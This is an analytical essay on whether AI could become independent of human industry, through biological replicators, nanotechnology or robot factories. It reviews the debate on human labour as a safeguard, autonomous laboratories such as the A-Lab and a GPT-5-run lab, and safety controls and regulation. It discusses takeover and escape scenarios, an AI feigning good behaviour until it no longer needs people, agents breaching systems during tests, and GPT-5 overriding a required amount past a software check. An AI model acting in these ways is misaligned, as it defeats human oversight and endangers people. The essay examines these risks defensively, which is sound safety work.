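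### A precondition or a product?

Automated production does not seem to need assemblers, since neither NASA's lunar design nor Binder's growth calculations depend on them. Molecular machines would not free production from outside supplies either, because Drexler's replicator needs a bath of suitable molecules. These would probably be much easier to make than the parts an ordinary robot factory imports. Acetylene, for instance, is a cheap industrial gas with two carbon atoms per molecule, while chips require thousands of specialised suppliers. If a nanofactory could make good processors from simple chemicals, as Drexler hoped in 1981, it would remove the need to import chips, which are the hardest imported part to replace. This is the best reason to think that molecular manufacturing could matter to the production claim as well as to growth. However, robots might learn to run existing chip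 factories without people first.

It is uncertain whether nanotechnology would come before or after a large robot industry. Forethought treats it as the last stage of an industrial explosion but allows that AI might develop it quickly, before robot factories had multiplied. The early doublings could then be much faster than one a year. Experiments so far suggest this would be difficult, because progress depends on delicate equipment and many trials. An automated industry could build thousands of microscopes and vacuum chambers and run them day and night, so assemblers seem more likely to result from such an industry than to start it.

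## The scenario of an AI that builds its own industry from biology

The first molecular assembler is hard to build because there is no existing assembler to build it with. Living cells might solve this problem, since they are full of molecular machines and already copy themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI far more capable than people could start from biology and soon need no human factories. If they are right, AI could become independent of human production before a robot industry exists.

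Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early version of the idea in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he guessed that an AI able to predict how proteins fold might get from there to advanced nanotechnology in about a week. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) claimed more generally that a sufficiently capable AI would have little difficulty becoming overwhelmingly powerful "independent of human infrastructure", and used nanotechnology as his example. The fullest version is *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

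### The argument in four premises

Put together, these texts make roughly the following argument:

1. Life shows that molecular replicators work. Microscopic organisms that live on sunlight can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes can build any protein for which they receive instructions.
2. Deliberate design could go well beyond what evolution has produced, because evolution searches slowly and has to work with weak materials.
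3. Existing services could make the first pieces. Companies already produce DNA and proteins to order, so the AI would not need a factory of its own to begin.
4. Those pieces could build stronger and more precise tools, which could eventually build large machines.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the result could be tiny factories that double every hour, run on sunlight, take their materials from the air and join together to build things as large as power plants. They present this as their best guess and say the book's main argument doesn't depend on it. The takeover story in the book deliberately leaves out any general ability to build with atomic precision. Someone could therefore reject all four premises and still accept their warning about AI.

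### Human production as a safeguard

The scenario matters for safety because AI systems currently need people to stay running. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would also doom itself. Power stations would break down without workers to repair them, and AI chips last only about five to seven years. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have a reason to keep the necessary workers alive, and people could stop it by refusing to work. (An AI that didn't care about its own future would have no such reason.)

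Refusing to supply electricity would work much faster than refusing to supply chips. If chips failed at random after an average of six years, almost a fifth would still work after ten. An AI that had secured its own power could spend those years trying to build a chip industry. One reader complained that AI Impacts' post overlooked obvious partial solutions to the AI's problems, and a stock of existing chips seems to be one.

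AI Impacts also points out that an AI couldn't be confident of its independence without testing it. People might find it very hard to tell whether an AI was deceiving them about its goals, but they would more easily notice it making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid. This is a good argument about robot factories, which are large and need deliveries, but it is weaker for the biological route, where early work could look like ordinary research.

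### If people keep working anyway

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone for AI. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. AIs would have to reach that point before they could kill everyone without destroying themselves. But Cotra thinks they could get there partly by manipulating or coercing people, and that they might take control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work.

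AI Impacts replies that the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, which is much harder to get than that of a small, selected group. However, most of these people wouldn't need much persuading. Power station workers already supply data centres with electricity for wages, whether or not they approve of how it is used, and an AI that controlled a rich company could keep paying them. To withhold their work, people would have to recognise the danger, agree about it and act together, and an AI could try to prevent any of these.

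The safeguard is therefore much stronger against sudden extinction than against loss of control. Even against extinction, it does not protect everyone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. Forty million would be about 0.5% of the world's population. Those workers also depend on farmers, doctors and many others, but a purely selfish AI would still have no practical reason to protect most of humanity.

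The number of people needed to keep the AIs running will fall as robots take over more of the work. Cotra worries that once it reaches thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough. A smaller workforce might find it easier to organise a strike, but it would also be easier to bribe or guard.

Lee doubts that the number of people needed could fall to thousands before robots can do nearly everything. Even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do the rest. People would also have to be on site to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. These jobs are scattered around the world, so one small group couldn't do them all. Lee therefore thinks an AI-run society in which people followed instructions through earpieces would still need tens of millions of them.

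### How far design could go beyond evolution

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Cells contain rotating motors, pumps and a protein that carries cargo along fibres at up to 200 steps a second. They can also make materials other than protein. In bone, for instance, proteins guide calcium and phosphorus into a hard mineral structure. But organisms make far fewer kinds of product than an industry does.

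For the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why evolution leaves so much room for improvement. A helpful mutation takes many generations to spread through a population, roughly

*t* = 2 ln(*N*) / *s*,

where *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the reproductive advantage. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, this comes to 768 generations. (The supplement gives 2,763 for a population of a million, but that is the result for a 1% advantage. At 3% it should be about 920.) Most such mutations also die out by chance before they can spread.

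Evolution has even more trouble with improvements that need several changes at once. If a useful structure requires five genes, each present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, whereas an engineer can make all five changes together. A nerve in the giraffe's neck runs from the brain down to the heart and back up to the throat because the giraffe inherited this route from fish and evolution can't easily change it in one step.

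Proteins are also weak, because the forces that hold them in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. This helps evolution, since a small change is less likely to ruin the whole structure, but a designer could choose stronger materials. The supplement gives the example of Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel of diamond or a similar material that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might well fail. The calculation suggests how much better such a cell could be but doesn't help much with building one.

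Biological materials have several limits that could carry over to machines made from them. In a 2013 discussion thread, *For FAI*, a biologist pointed out that life makes nearly everything from a few dozen standard building blocks, usually in water, and uses a lot of energy to keep itself in repair. About 10% of large proteins contain a wrong unit, which for a protein of 500 units means roughly one mistake in 5,000. This is far more accurate than the mechanosynthesis experiments, in which several per cent of attempts failed. Cells can function despite the mistakes because they tolerate faulty parts and keep replacing them, but a rigid machine might not be able to.

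The biologist also compared genes to a recipe rather than a blueprint. A recipe doesn't state how fluffy a cake will be, which depends on how the ingredients interact in the oven. Similarly, a small genetic change can have almost no effect or alter many traits at once, which makes it hard to design an organism part by part.

Another participant replied that some of these limits come from life's history. Organisms work in water because they evolved there, but a designer could choose something else. Design can make a large difference, as with aircraft, which carry cargo ten thousand times as heavy as the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed.

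The biologist partly agreed but noted that aircraft rely on concentrated fuel and a large industry. This seems the most important objection to the second premise. An aircraft can outperform a bird partly because it doesn't have to find its own fuel or produce more aircraft. Engineers have often improved on life by giving up closure, but the scenario requires machines that outperform life and also supply themselves. That may be possible, but the usual examples of technology outperforming nature don't show that it is.

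### How much testing the AI would need

The third premise is true, because anyone can buy custom-made biological molecules, though suppliers may screen the orders. But the AI would still have to find out which molecules would work. Ordinary drug and protein research involves many failures, and developing a new kind of replicator would presumably involve more.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in another part of the supplement, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but they think better reasoning would greatly reduce the wait. An AI could get more out of existing data, run many tests at once, or build something that works no matter which of several theories is correct.

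Suppose a project would take people ten years, eight spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but the project would still take two years. To finish in a week, it would also have to reduce the waiting about a hundredfold. Whether it could depends on how many tests have to be run one after another, because a laboratory can run a thousand tests at once but can't start the second round until it has the results of the first.

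The supplement uses the Human Genome Project as evidence that clever people can remove such bottlenecks. Planners expected the project to take fifteen years, but it finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods. This shows how much good methods can help, but the project had already been running for about eleven years by then. Mapping the genome was also a clearer goal than inventing a replicator, since everyone knew that the genome existed and what a finished map would look like.

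Progress on protein folding is better evidence for Yudkowsky's side. He recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve the problem, and that he heard this less often after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 began predicting protein structures accurately. Computation can evidently solve some design problems that look impossibly hard. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of structures determined by experiment, and nobody has a similar collection for machines unlike anything in nature. The mechanosynthesis results suggest a similar limit, because calculation predicted some reactions well but others still required experiments.

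Little research exists on how long the whole process might take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It recommends choosing one technology, stating how many AIs are working on it and how capable they are, and then estimating the time they would need. Epoch's staff could think of only one public example, Binder's work on solar power. Without a similar estimate for biological replicators, there is little evidence for either Yudkowsky's guess of a week or a confident forecast of decades.

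### From a working molecule to an industry

The fourth premise requires the largest advance, because a molecule that performs one reaction, a replicator that lives on prepared chemicals and a self-sufficient industry are very different achievements. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on proteins to connect them, since proteins can move and join other materials. They think genes could almost certainly produce a tiny arm able to place individual atoms. The arm's absence from nature is weak evidence against it, because evolution might never have found something that is useless until complete, but nobody has designed an arm that works.

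Energy would also limit how fast the replicators could grow. Suppose they use sunlight at 10% efficiency, which gives about 20 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, and need 20 megajoules to make each kilogram of new replicators. A layer weighing 5 grams per square metre, about five thousandths of a millimetre thick, could then double in about an hour. At a kilogram per square metre, which is still light for a machine, doubling would take at least eight days. Hourly doubling on sunlight is therefore plausible for a thin film of microscopic replicators but not for the large structures they would eventually have to build. Growth would slow further once they had covered the available ground.

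Some bacteria double in well under an hour, but they have not taken over the planet because they run out of food and compete with one another. Designed replicators might face the same limits. A participant in the 2013 thread recalled a physics professor's remark that we already have "grey goo", the popular name for runaway replicators, and call it bacteria. Another participant imagined something closer to a mine, where machinery turns electricity and purified ingredients into copies of itself. That would avoid the food shortage, but the machinery would depend on deliveries, like Drexler's replicator in its chemical bath.

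Computing is a further problem, because the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in air are enough to make wood or diamond but not today's processors. Brains show that living matter can compute very efficiently, but AI models run on chips, and nobody has built a biological computer that could run them. The replicators could instead build tools to make conventional chips, but they would then face many of the existing chip industry's difficulties. Partial success might still be dangerous, because if replicators supplied only electricity and basic materials, the AI could run on existing chips for years while it developed the rest of its industry.

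### Robot factories would end the dependence too

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a post on an online forum, argues that human production won't remain a safeguard even if Drexler's machines are impossible and life is already the best possible technology at the molecular scale. Living things can build large machines, as people do. A designed species could perhaps grow quickly, as animals do, and then build power stations and chip factories by instinct.

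DNA can store about 215 petabytes per gram, so such a species could easily carry the plans. A gram could hold about six million copies of the 34-gigabyte description of NASA's lunar factory. However, designing a creature that can carry out the plans is much harder than storing them, and nobody knows how to do it. One commenter suggested that AIs could control large biological robots remotely, so the robots wouldn't need to think.

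The post then argues that even if these mixed biological and mechanical systems are impossible, robot factories could still make more robot factories without any new physics. Once those factories could run without people, the safeguard would be gone. This part of the argument is hard to fault, and it agrees with the calculations for a fully automated economy.

The post is less convincing about speed. It cites Carl Feynman's estimate that such factories could double in about five weeks, roughly ten times as fast as Binder's estimate for an economy using current production methods. One commenter guessed that a machine shop would need about five years to make most of its own equipment, even excluding the electronics and some other difficult parts. But that guess was for a single shop working alone, which is much slower than an economy of specialised factories.

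Another objection in the comments is that the post skips an intermediate stage, in which machines make most of what they need but still import some parts. That stage could last a long time, and while it did, people could still stop the growth by withholding those parts.

### How much warning people would get

The slower routes would also give people more time to react. Suppose that a system has to grow a millionfold before it can replace human industry, and that people notice it when it reaches 1% of its final size. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, and the last hundredfold takes 6.6:

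| Type of system | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular replicators, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine them | 1 hour | 20 hours | 7 hours |
| Mixed biological and mechanical system (illustrative) | 2 weeks | 9 months | 3 months |
| Robot factories, on Feynman's estimate | 5 weeks | 2 years | 8 months |
| Robot factories using current methods | 1 year | 20 years | 6½ years |

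With seven hours of warning, a government could do very little that it hadn't prepared in advance, so any useful precautions, such as limits on AI capabilities or on access to laboratories, would have to come before the replicators existed. With six years, governments could inspect factories, change laws or cut off supplies. The table leaves out the time needed to design the first working system, which could be much longer than the growth phase and might also give people some warning. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* points out that the visible phase would be shorter if the first robot factories started in secret, or if ordinary factories built many of them at once.

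People would also have to recognise robot factories as a warning. The factories would be easy to see, but most people would probably welcome them because they made useful things cheaply. A commenter on the post argued that an AI that needed robot factories to replace people would behave very well until those factories could run alone. Its makers would think they had succeeded in giving it good goals, and would find out otherwise only when it no longer needed people. The commenter also thought that a slow route might give people "two or three shots at alignment" instead of one.

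In their debate, Cotra put the chance that AI will become self-sufficient within ten years at more than 50%, while Lee put the chance within twenty years at less than 10% and thought it might never happen. They disagree partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on much of this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

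Cotra wants researchers to estimate how many people the AI supply chain needs and to track how that number changes. The number would be a useful measure of progress towards independence through robots, because it should fall gradually as machines take over the work in mines, power stations and chip plants. It would give little warning of independence through biology, because the AI could still need tens of millions of people until shortly before it needed none.

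## Laboratories and machines run by AI systems

Developing molecular assemblers or designed replicators would take a lot of experimental work. AI systems already direct some experiments in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the tests and automated equipment runs them. The equipment consists of ordinary robot arms, furnaces and liquid dispensers, so these laboratories don't need new manufacturing technology. They still need people, though, and claims about what one of the best-known laboratories made have been disputed.

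### How the A-Lab made materials

Researchers in Berkeley, California, built the A-Lab to make inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, described a run of 17 days, which worked as follows:

1. A program searched a database of calculated materials for compounds that should be stable but that nobody had recorded making. It dropped those with toxic, radioactive or very rare elements and those that would react with air. That left 146, and the researchers picked 57 whose ingredients were easy to obtain.
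2. A machine learning model suggested up to five sets of ingredients for each target, based on published recipes for similar materials. Another model chose the temperature.
3. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine.
4. Software compared the X-ray pattern with those of known and predicted materials and estimated how much of the sample was the target.
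5. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program used the reactions seen so far to propose a better recipe.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes. People filled the bottles of powder, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with equipment faults, which averaged 3.9% over a year and a half. If that rate is per sample, a run of this size would have about 14 faults, or nearly one a day.

The original paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets, and two more after people intervened. At that pace, one laboratory could have produced hundreds of new materials a year.

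### The dispute over what it had made

Chemists at Princeton and University College London checked the results and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, looked most closely at 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. They found at least one error in 35 of them:

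- In 24 cases, the predicted crystal had each metal in its own positions, but the data gave no reason to prefer it to a known version with the metals mixed at random.
- In 18 cases, the calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one too badly to prove anything.
- In 8 cases, the structure that the team compared with the data was not the one it had predicted.
- In 3 cases, the compound was already in the standard reference database.

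One target was a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. If the two metals had been arranged in the predicted order, the X-ray pattern would have had extra peaks, including one at about 21 degrees, but it had none of them. The sample looked like an ordinary blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Five other products were related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used in several variants.

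Most of these mistakes occurred because standard calculations can't easily represent a crystal position that two elements share. The database of predictions therefore contained only ordered crystals, so a known material with mixed metals could look like a new one.

In January 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explained that they had meant the materials were new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They had also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 successes, called the other four inconclusive and removed one compound because it had been in the training data. Outside reviewers checked this analysis. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. (These 36 are not the same group as the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

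The correction doesn't refute the main criticism. Under its test, a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success, so a sample can pass and still be a material that chemists already knew. I therefore consider the A-Lab a fairly good demonstration that software and robots can find a recipe they haven't been given, but not evidence that they can discover materials.

Better prediction software has not removed the problem. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, writes that these tools still often misidentify known disordered materials as new ordered ones. In one of his examples, chemists made a compound that Microsoft's MatterGen had predicted, and it came out disordered.

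### How a closed loop can build on its errors

The A-Lab's software used its own judgements to decide what to do next, so a false success would end the search for that target. A misidentified product could also enter its record of reactions, which it used to skip recipes whose results it could already infer. This cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%, so one wrong entry could rule out many useful experiments.

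False successes make up a larger share of reported successes when real ones are rare. Suppose a laboratory's software recognises every real success but also counts 10% of failures as successes. If 30% of recipes work, then out of 100 attempts it will report 30 real successes and 7 false ones, so about a fifth of its reported successes are wrong. If only 5% of recipes work, it will report 5 real successes and an average of 9.5 false ones, so about two-thirds are wrong.

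An AI system looking for a better chip material or a new tool for mechanosynthesis would probably have trouble telling false successes from real ones. Faster robots would not help, since they would produce false successes as quickly as real ones. If the system used those results to design its next experiments, it could spend a long time improving something that never worked.

### GPT-5 in an automated biology laboratory

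The best-documented recent system connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues used it to look for a cheaper way to make proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The reaction needs many ingredients, including salts, sugars, amino acids and DNA, and their effects depend on one another, so finding a good mixture takes many trials.

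GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times. A program checked that the design used only available ingredients and permitted amounts. Robot arms moved the plate between machines that dispensed the liquids, kept the plate warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the test protein glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

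The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months. The ingredients for the best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best published mixture, and it produced 27% more protein per litre.

People did much the same jobs in this project as at the A-Lab:

| Task | A-Lab | GPT-5 at Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | People | People |
| Choose the experiments | Software | GPT-5 |
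| Program the equipment | People | People |
| Load the materials | People | People |
| Carry out the experiments | Robots | Robots |
| Confirm the best results | People, by re-analysing X-ray patterns | People, by repeating the best mixtures in tubes |

Ginkgo's staff also did a lot of troubleshooting. At first, results for the same mixture often varied by more than 40% within a plate. Staff changed some of the ingredient solutions so the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. They also bought extra ingredients GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the bacterial extract.

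GPT-5 gained access to the internet and, at about the same time, to the paper describing the previous best mixture. The next round brought a large improvement, but it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed.

GPT-5 was probably responsible for only part of the 40% cost reduction. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the previous mixture's cost, and the laboratory's standard procedure used fixed, lower amounts of both. Based on the published costs, this change alone would have lowered the cost to about $560 a gram if the yield had stayed the same, which is about half of the total saving. However, the yield might have fallen without GPT-5's changes to the rest of the mixture.

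The $422 figure also comes from tubes that people prepared by hand. In the robots' plates, the same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein per litre, which was little better than the previous record for plates. Another of GPT-5's mixtures made nearly three times that record, though its results varied widely. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six were produced at levels visible in a standard test.

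All of this comes from the two companies involved. A Ginkgo press release on ManufacturingTomorrow says that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed and that Ginkgo was already selling the new mixture.

### Many experiments but few rounds

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes iteration as the bottleneck in much of biology and says that autonomous laboratories can remove it. The Ginkgo project clearly removed the limit on how many mixtures a team could test. But it completed only six rounds in six months, and GPT-5 could learn from a result only when it designed a later round.

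The last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each, although a reaction usually needed only 20 hours. Much of the delay must have come from other causes, such as preparing materials or waiting for shared equipment. Better automation could probably shorten the delay a lot. If a round took two days, the laboratory could complete about 90 in six months.

Having few rounds would be a much bigger handicap in building a molecular machine, where each step would depend on the last, than it was here, where the goal was to adjust a known recipe.

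### Preventing accidents

An AI system can accidentally overheat a furnace, swing a robot arm into a technician or mix two chemicals that react violently. Engineers usually guard against such accidents with interlocks, which stop a machine when conditions are unsafe. A switch on a door, for example, can cut the power to a robot arm when someone walks in.

An AI system should not be able to change the safety interlocks on equipment it runs. For example, a fuse that melts at a certain temperature will turn off a furnace regardless of the software, while a temperature limit in a settings file protects people only as long as nothing edits the file.

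Software checks can fail. Smith and colleagues found serious design errors in two of the 480 plates in the main experiment. A unit conversion mistake left only glucose and ribose in every well of one plate. In the other, GPT-5 tried to override the required amount of a standard ingredient to make room for others. The design passed the check and the wells received too much liquid, so the team fixed the check. Nothing dangerous happened, but a similar gap in the checks could be serious in a laboratory that handled explosive or toxic materials.

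Physical interlocks protect only against hazards that their designers thought of. They may also stop work until someone inspects the machine, which makes it harder to run a laboratory or factory without people. I think this drawback is usually worth accepting, because an unattended machine that restarts itself after a fault can make the damage much worse.

### Checking results independently

The best protection against false results is a second measurement that doesn't rely on the AI system's own analysis. In the example where only 5% of recipes work, suppose a second test also accepts 10% of failures, but its errors are independent of the first test's. Only about 16% of the results that pass both tests would be false, compared with two-thirds after one test.

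The benefit depends on the tests making different mistakes. A second program that read the same X-ray pattern using the same list of ordered crystals would probably make many of the same errors. Measuring which elements a sample contains would give new information, but Leeman and colleagues point out that this gives only an average if the sample is a mixture.

Asking another AI system for its opinion is a weaker check. In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, a language model acting as a senior scientist graded GPT-5's designs. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling in two later rounds that had no grading. The grades couldn't have replaced the experiments, though they may still have been useful.

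### Approving irreversible steps

Most mistakes do little harm if a laboratory can throw away a bad sample and try again. Some actions are harder to undo, such as releasing waste, shipping a product or using up the only sample of a material. People should have to approve these before the equipment can carry them out.

Human reviewers could not realistically approve every experiment. At one minute each, reviewing Ginkgo's 36,000 mixtures would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, and the reviewer would probably stop paying attention long before the end. Reviewing the 580 or so plates instead, at five minutes each, would take about 48 hours. Better still, routine experiments could run within agreed limits, with people reviewing only the steps that could do lasting damage.

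Waiting a few hours for approval would not slow these laboratories much at present, because a round takes three weeks. The delay would matter more if rounds took a day, and companies might then be tempted to remove the approval step. The person approving also needs a source of information other than the AI system's summary, because an error in the summary could lead them to approve the wrong thing.

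### Keeping AI systems to their task

An AI system might also use equipment or computers unrelated to its assignment. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had taken part and that they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The reported targets in both cases were computer systems, not physical equipment.

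These agents were taking part in hacking tests, so their behaviour may not be typical of AI systems that run laboratories. But the incidents show that capable agents can get past barriers their developers believed would contain them. A laboratory should therefore give an AI system access only to what its task requires, and should use more than one barrier.

The two laboratories did some of this. The A-Lab's equipment was on a network with no internet access, although the computer that controlled it was online. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 eventually had internet access, but it could only send the laboratory plate designs in a fixed format and could not write new instructions for the machines. These limits prevented some useful experiments, but they would also have left a badly behaved model few ways to misuse the equipment.

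Laboratories also need detailed logs of what the AI system did and how the equipment responded. These logs should be stored where the AI system can't edit them. They could reveal smaller violations before a serious one and help people work out what went wrong, but they would not stop a fast attack.

### What machinery rules require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will turn several of these precautions into law when it starts to apply in January 2027. It has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

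- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and area of movement.
- If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The regulation also bars machines from changing their own settings or rules, including while they are learning, if the change could create a hazard. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. A cautious engineer would want similar requirements for an AI-run factory, but the regulation does not specify how a manufacturer should prove that a learning system will stay within its limits.

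Outside approval is compulsory in fewer cases. According to a summary by the European Parliament, an independent body must assess machine learning systems with self-evolving behaviour when they perform safety functions. This requirement does not seem to apply if AI only plans a robot's work and a conventional device handles safety, which gives manufacturers a good reason to keep safety functions separate from the AI.

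The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear how many AI systems the rules cover. The term clearly includes a robot that keeps learning after it is sold. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it also includes systems that learned only during training, because their behaviour can still be hard to predict. That reading would cover most AI-controlled machines and bring more business to companies like Intertek. Regulators or courts might prefer a narrower reading.

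Some self-driving laboratories may be exempt, because the regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A permanent commercial laboratory built from standard robots would have a weaker claim than a one-off research project.

A robot factory that built machines only for its own use would still be subject to the rules, because the legal definition of a manufacturer includes companies that make machines for themselves. A manufacturer also has to be a person or an organisation, so someone would still be legally responsible for the machines in an expanding factory in Europe even if AI designed and built all of them.

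EU rules for AI in machinery are still changing. Under the original AI Act, some of these systems would have had to comply with both that law and the Machinery Regulation. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a 2026 amendment removed most of the overlap and required the European Commission to add suitable requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the deadline for this as 2 August 2028. Until these more detailed requirements are added, manufacturers will have only the general rules on self-evolving machines.

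The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, also has a new edition, published in 2025. It gives more detailed requirements for safety functions such as stopping a robot or limiting its speed, and covers cyberattacks that could make a robot unsafe. The standard is not designed specifically for AI that changes its own behaviour, but a company can still use it for an AI-controlled robot by having a separate safety controller enforce limits that the AI can't alter.

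Such a controller could prevent a robot from hitting anyone, but it wouldn't detect whether the robot was assembling a pump or a weapon. Machinery rules mostly cover dangers from the machine itself, so controlling what the machine makes requires other safeguards.

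## Limits on what automated machines may make

Early proposals to limit what machines may build were about molecular replicators, which still don't exist. The rules governments are writing now apply to 3D printers and to companies that sell DNA.

### Gray goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that replicators might escape and live off the natural world. Artificial "plants" with leaves no better than the solar cells of 1986 could crowd out real plants. Artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. Drexler called such replicators gray goo to stress that they could outcompete living things without being valuable.

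A runaway replicator would need complete closure outdoors, meaning it would have to find its own energy and raw materials, carry its own instructions and make all its parts. The replicator in Drexler's growth calculation could not do this because it needs a bath of prepared chemicals.

Drexler (2004) called the scenario of runaway replicators an "obsolete distraction" in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. He had included it in his book to make readers consider the risks of nanotechnology as well as the benefits, and had not expected swarms of tiny robots to dominate public discussion. He still thought physical law allowed such replicators, but he no longer thought manufacturers would need anything like them.

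*Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) argues that a nanofactory needs no free-moving replicators. Its machines would be fixed in place and rely on the factory for power, materials and instructions. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, compares a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Since these factories could still build more factories, Phoenix and Drexler conclude that nobody would have a reason to do the difficult extra engineering that a runaway replicator requires.

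This argument is convincing about companies that want to make cheap products, but less so about people who want a weapon. Jacobstein thinks a determined and sophisticated group could, with considerable difficulty, build replicators that spread in nature. The argument is also weak when applied to an AI that wanted to stop depending on people, because the AI would have a strong reason to seek complete closure. A nanofactory that can't escape could still make weapons, and Drexler thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology.

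### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, held a workshop on safety rules for molecular nanotechnology in February 1999. It announced the first public version in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The Foresight Institute also recommended that:

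- developers encrypt a replicator's instructions so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint;
- replicating systems keep records that investigators can trace;
- designs include limits such as termination dates, after which a device stops working;
- insurers give discounts to companies that follow the guidelines;
- companies share the means of developing the technology only with groups that accept the guidelines, while most finished products stay available to everyone.

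The encryption rule is meant to prevent evolution, which depends on small changes that leave an organism working. If every copying error ruins the blueprint, a faulty replicator can't build anything, so there is nothing for selection to improve. Encryption would not stop a designer who had the key and could write a new blueprint.

The guidelines are voluntary. The workshop modeled them on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which privately funded researchers followed though they didn't have to. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the nanotechnology guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but noted that people could relax them later, as they had relaxed the NIH rules.

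The guidelines had little effect on American law. Freitas and Merkle, who helped write them, report that the guidelines influenced a bill the House of Representatives passed in 2003. The House version called for a study of safety standards covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the use of encryption. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

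Nobody has built a replicator, so nobody has tested whether companies would follow the guidelines when that cost them money. Jacobstein's 2006 version includes scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein also concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most built-in controls. He suggests that defenders might need something like an immune system to find and disable dangerous replicators.

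### Leaving closure incomplete on purpose

An import can be a safeguard in a self-replicating factory because its supplier can stop the copying, though designers usually try to eliminate imports. The Foresight guidelines recommend two such safeguards, control by broadcast and dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin". The vitamin can be a raw material or a finished part.

In a broadcast design, the replicator has no stored description of itself, and an outside source sends it each step. Freitas and Merkle describe it as a remote-controlled manipulator that assembles a second one. The machine may be able to make all its own parts, but it lacks the instructions and stops when the transmission stops. This protects people only while they control the transmitter. In an AI-run factory, the AI would be the obvious source of instructions, so the AI and the machines together would no longer lack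 them.

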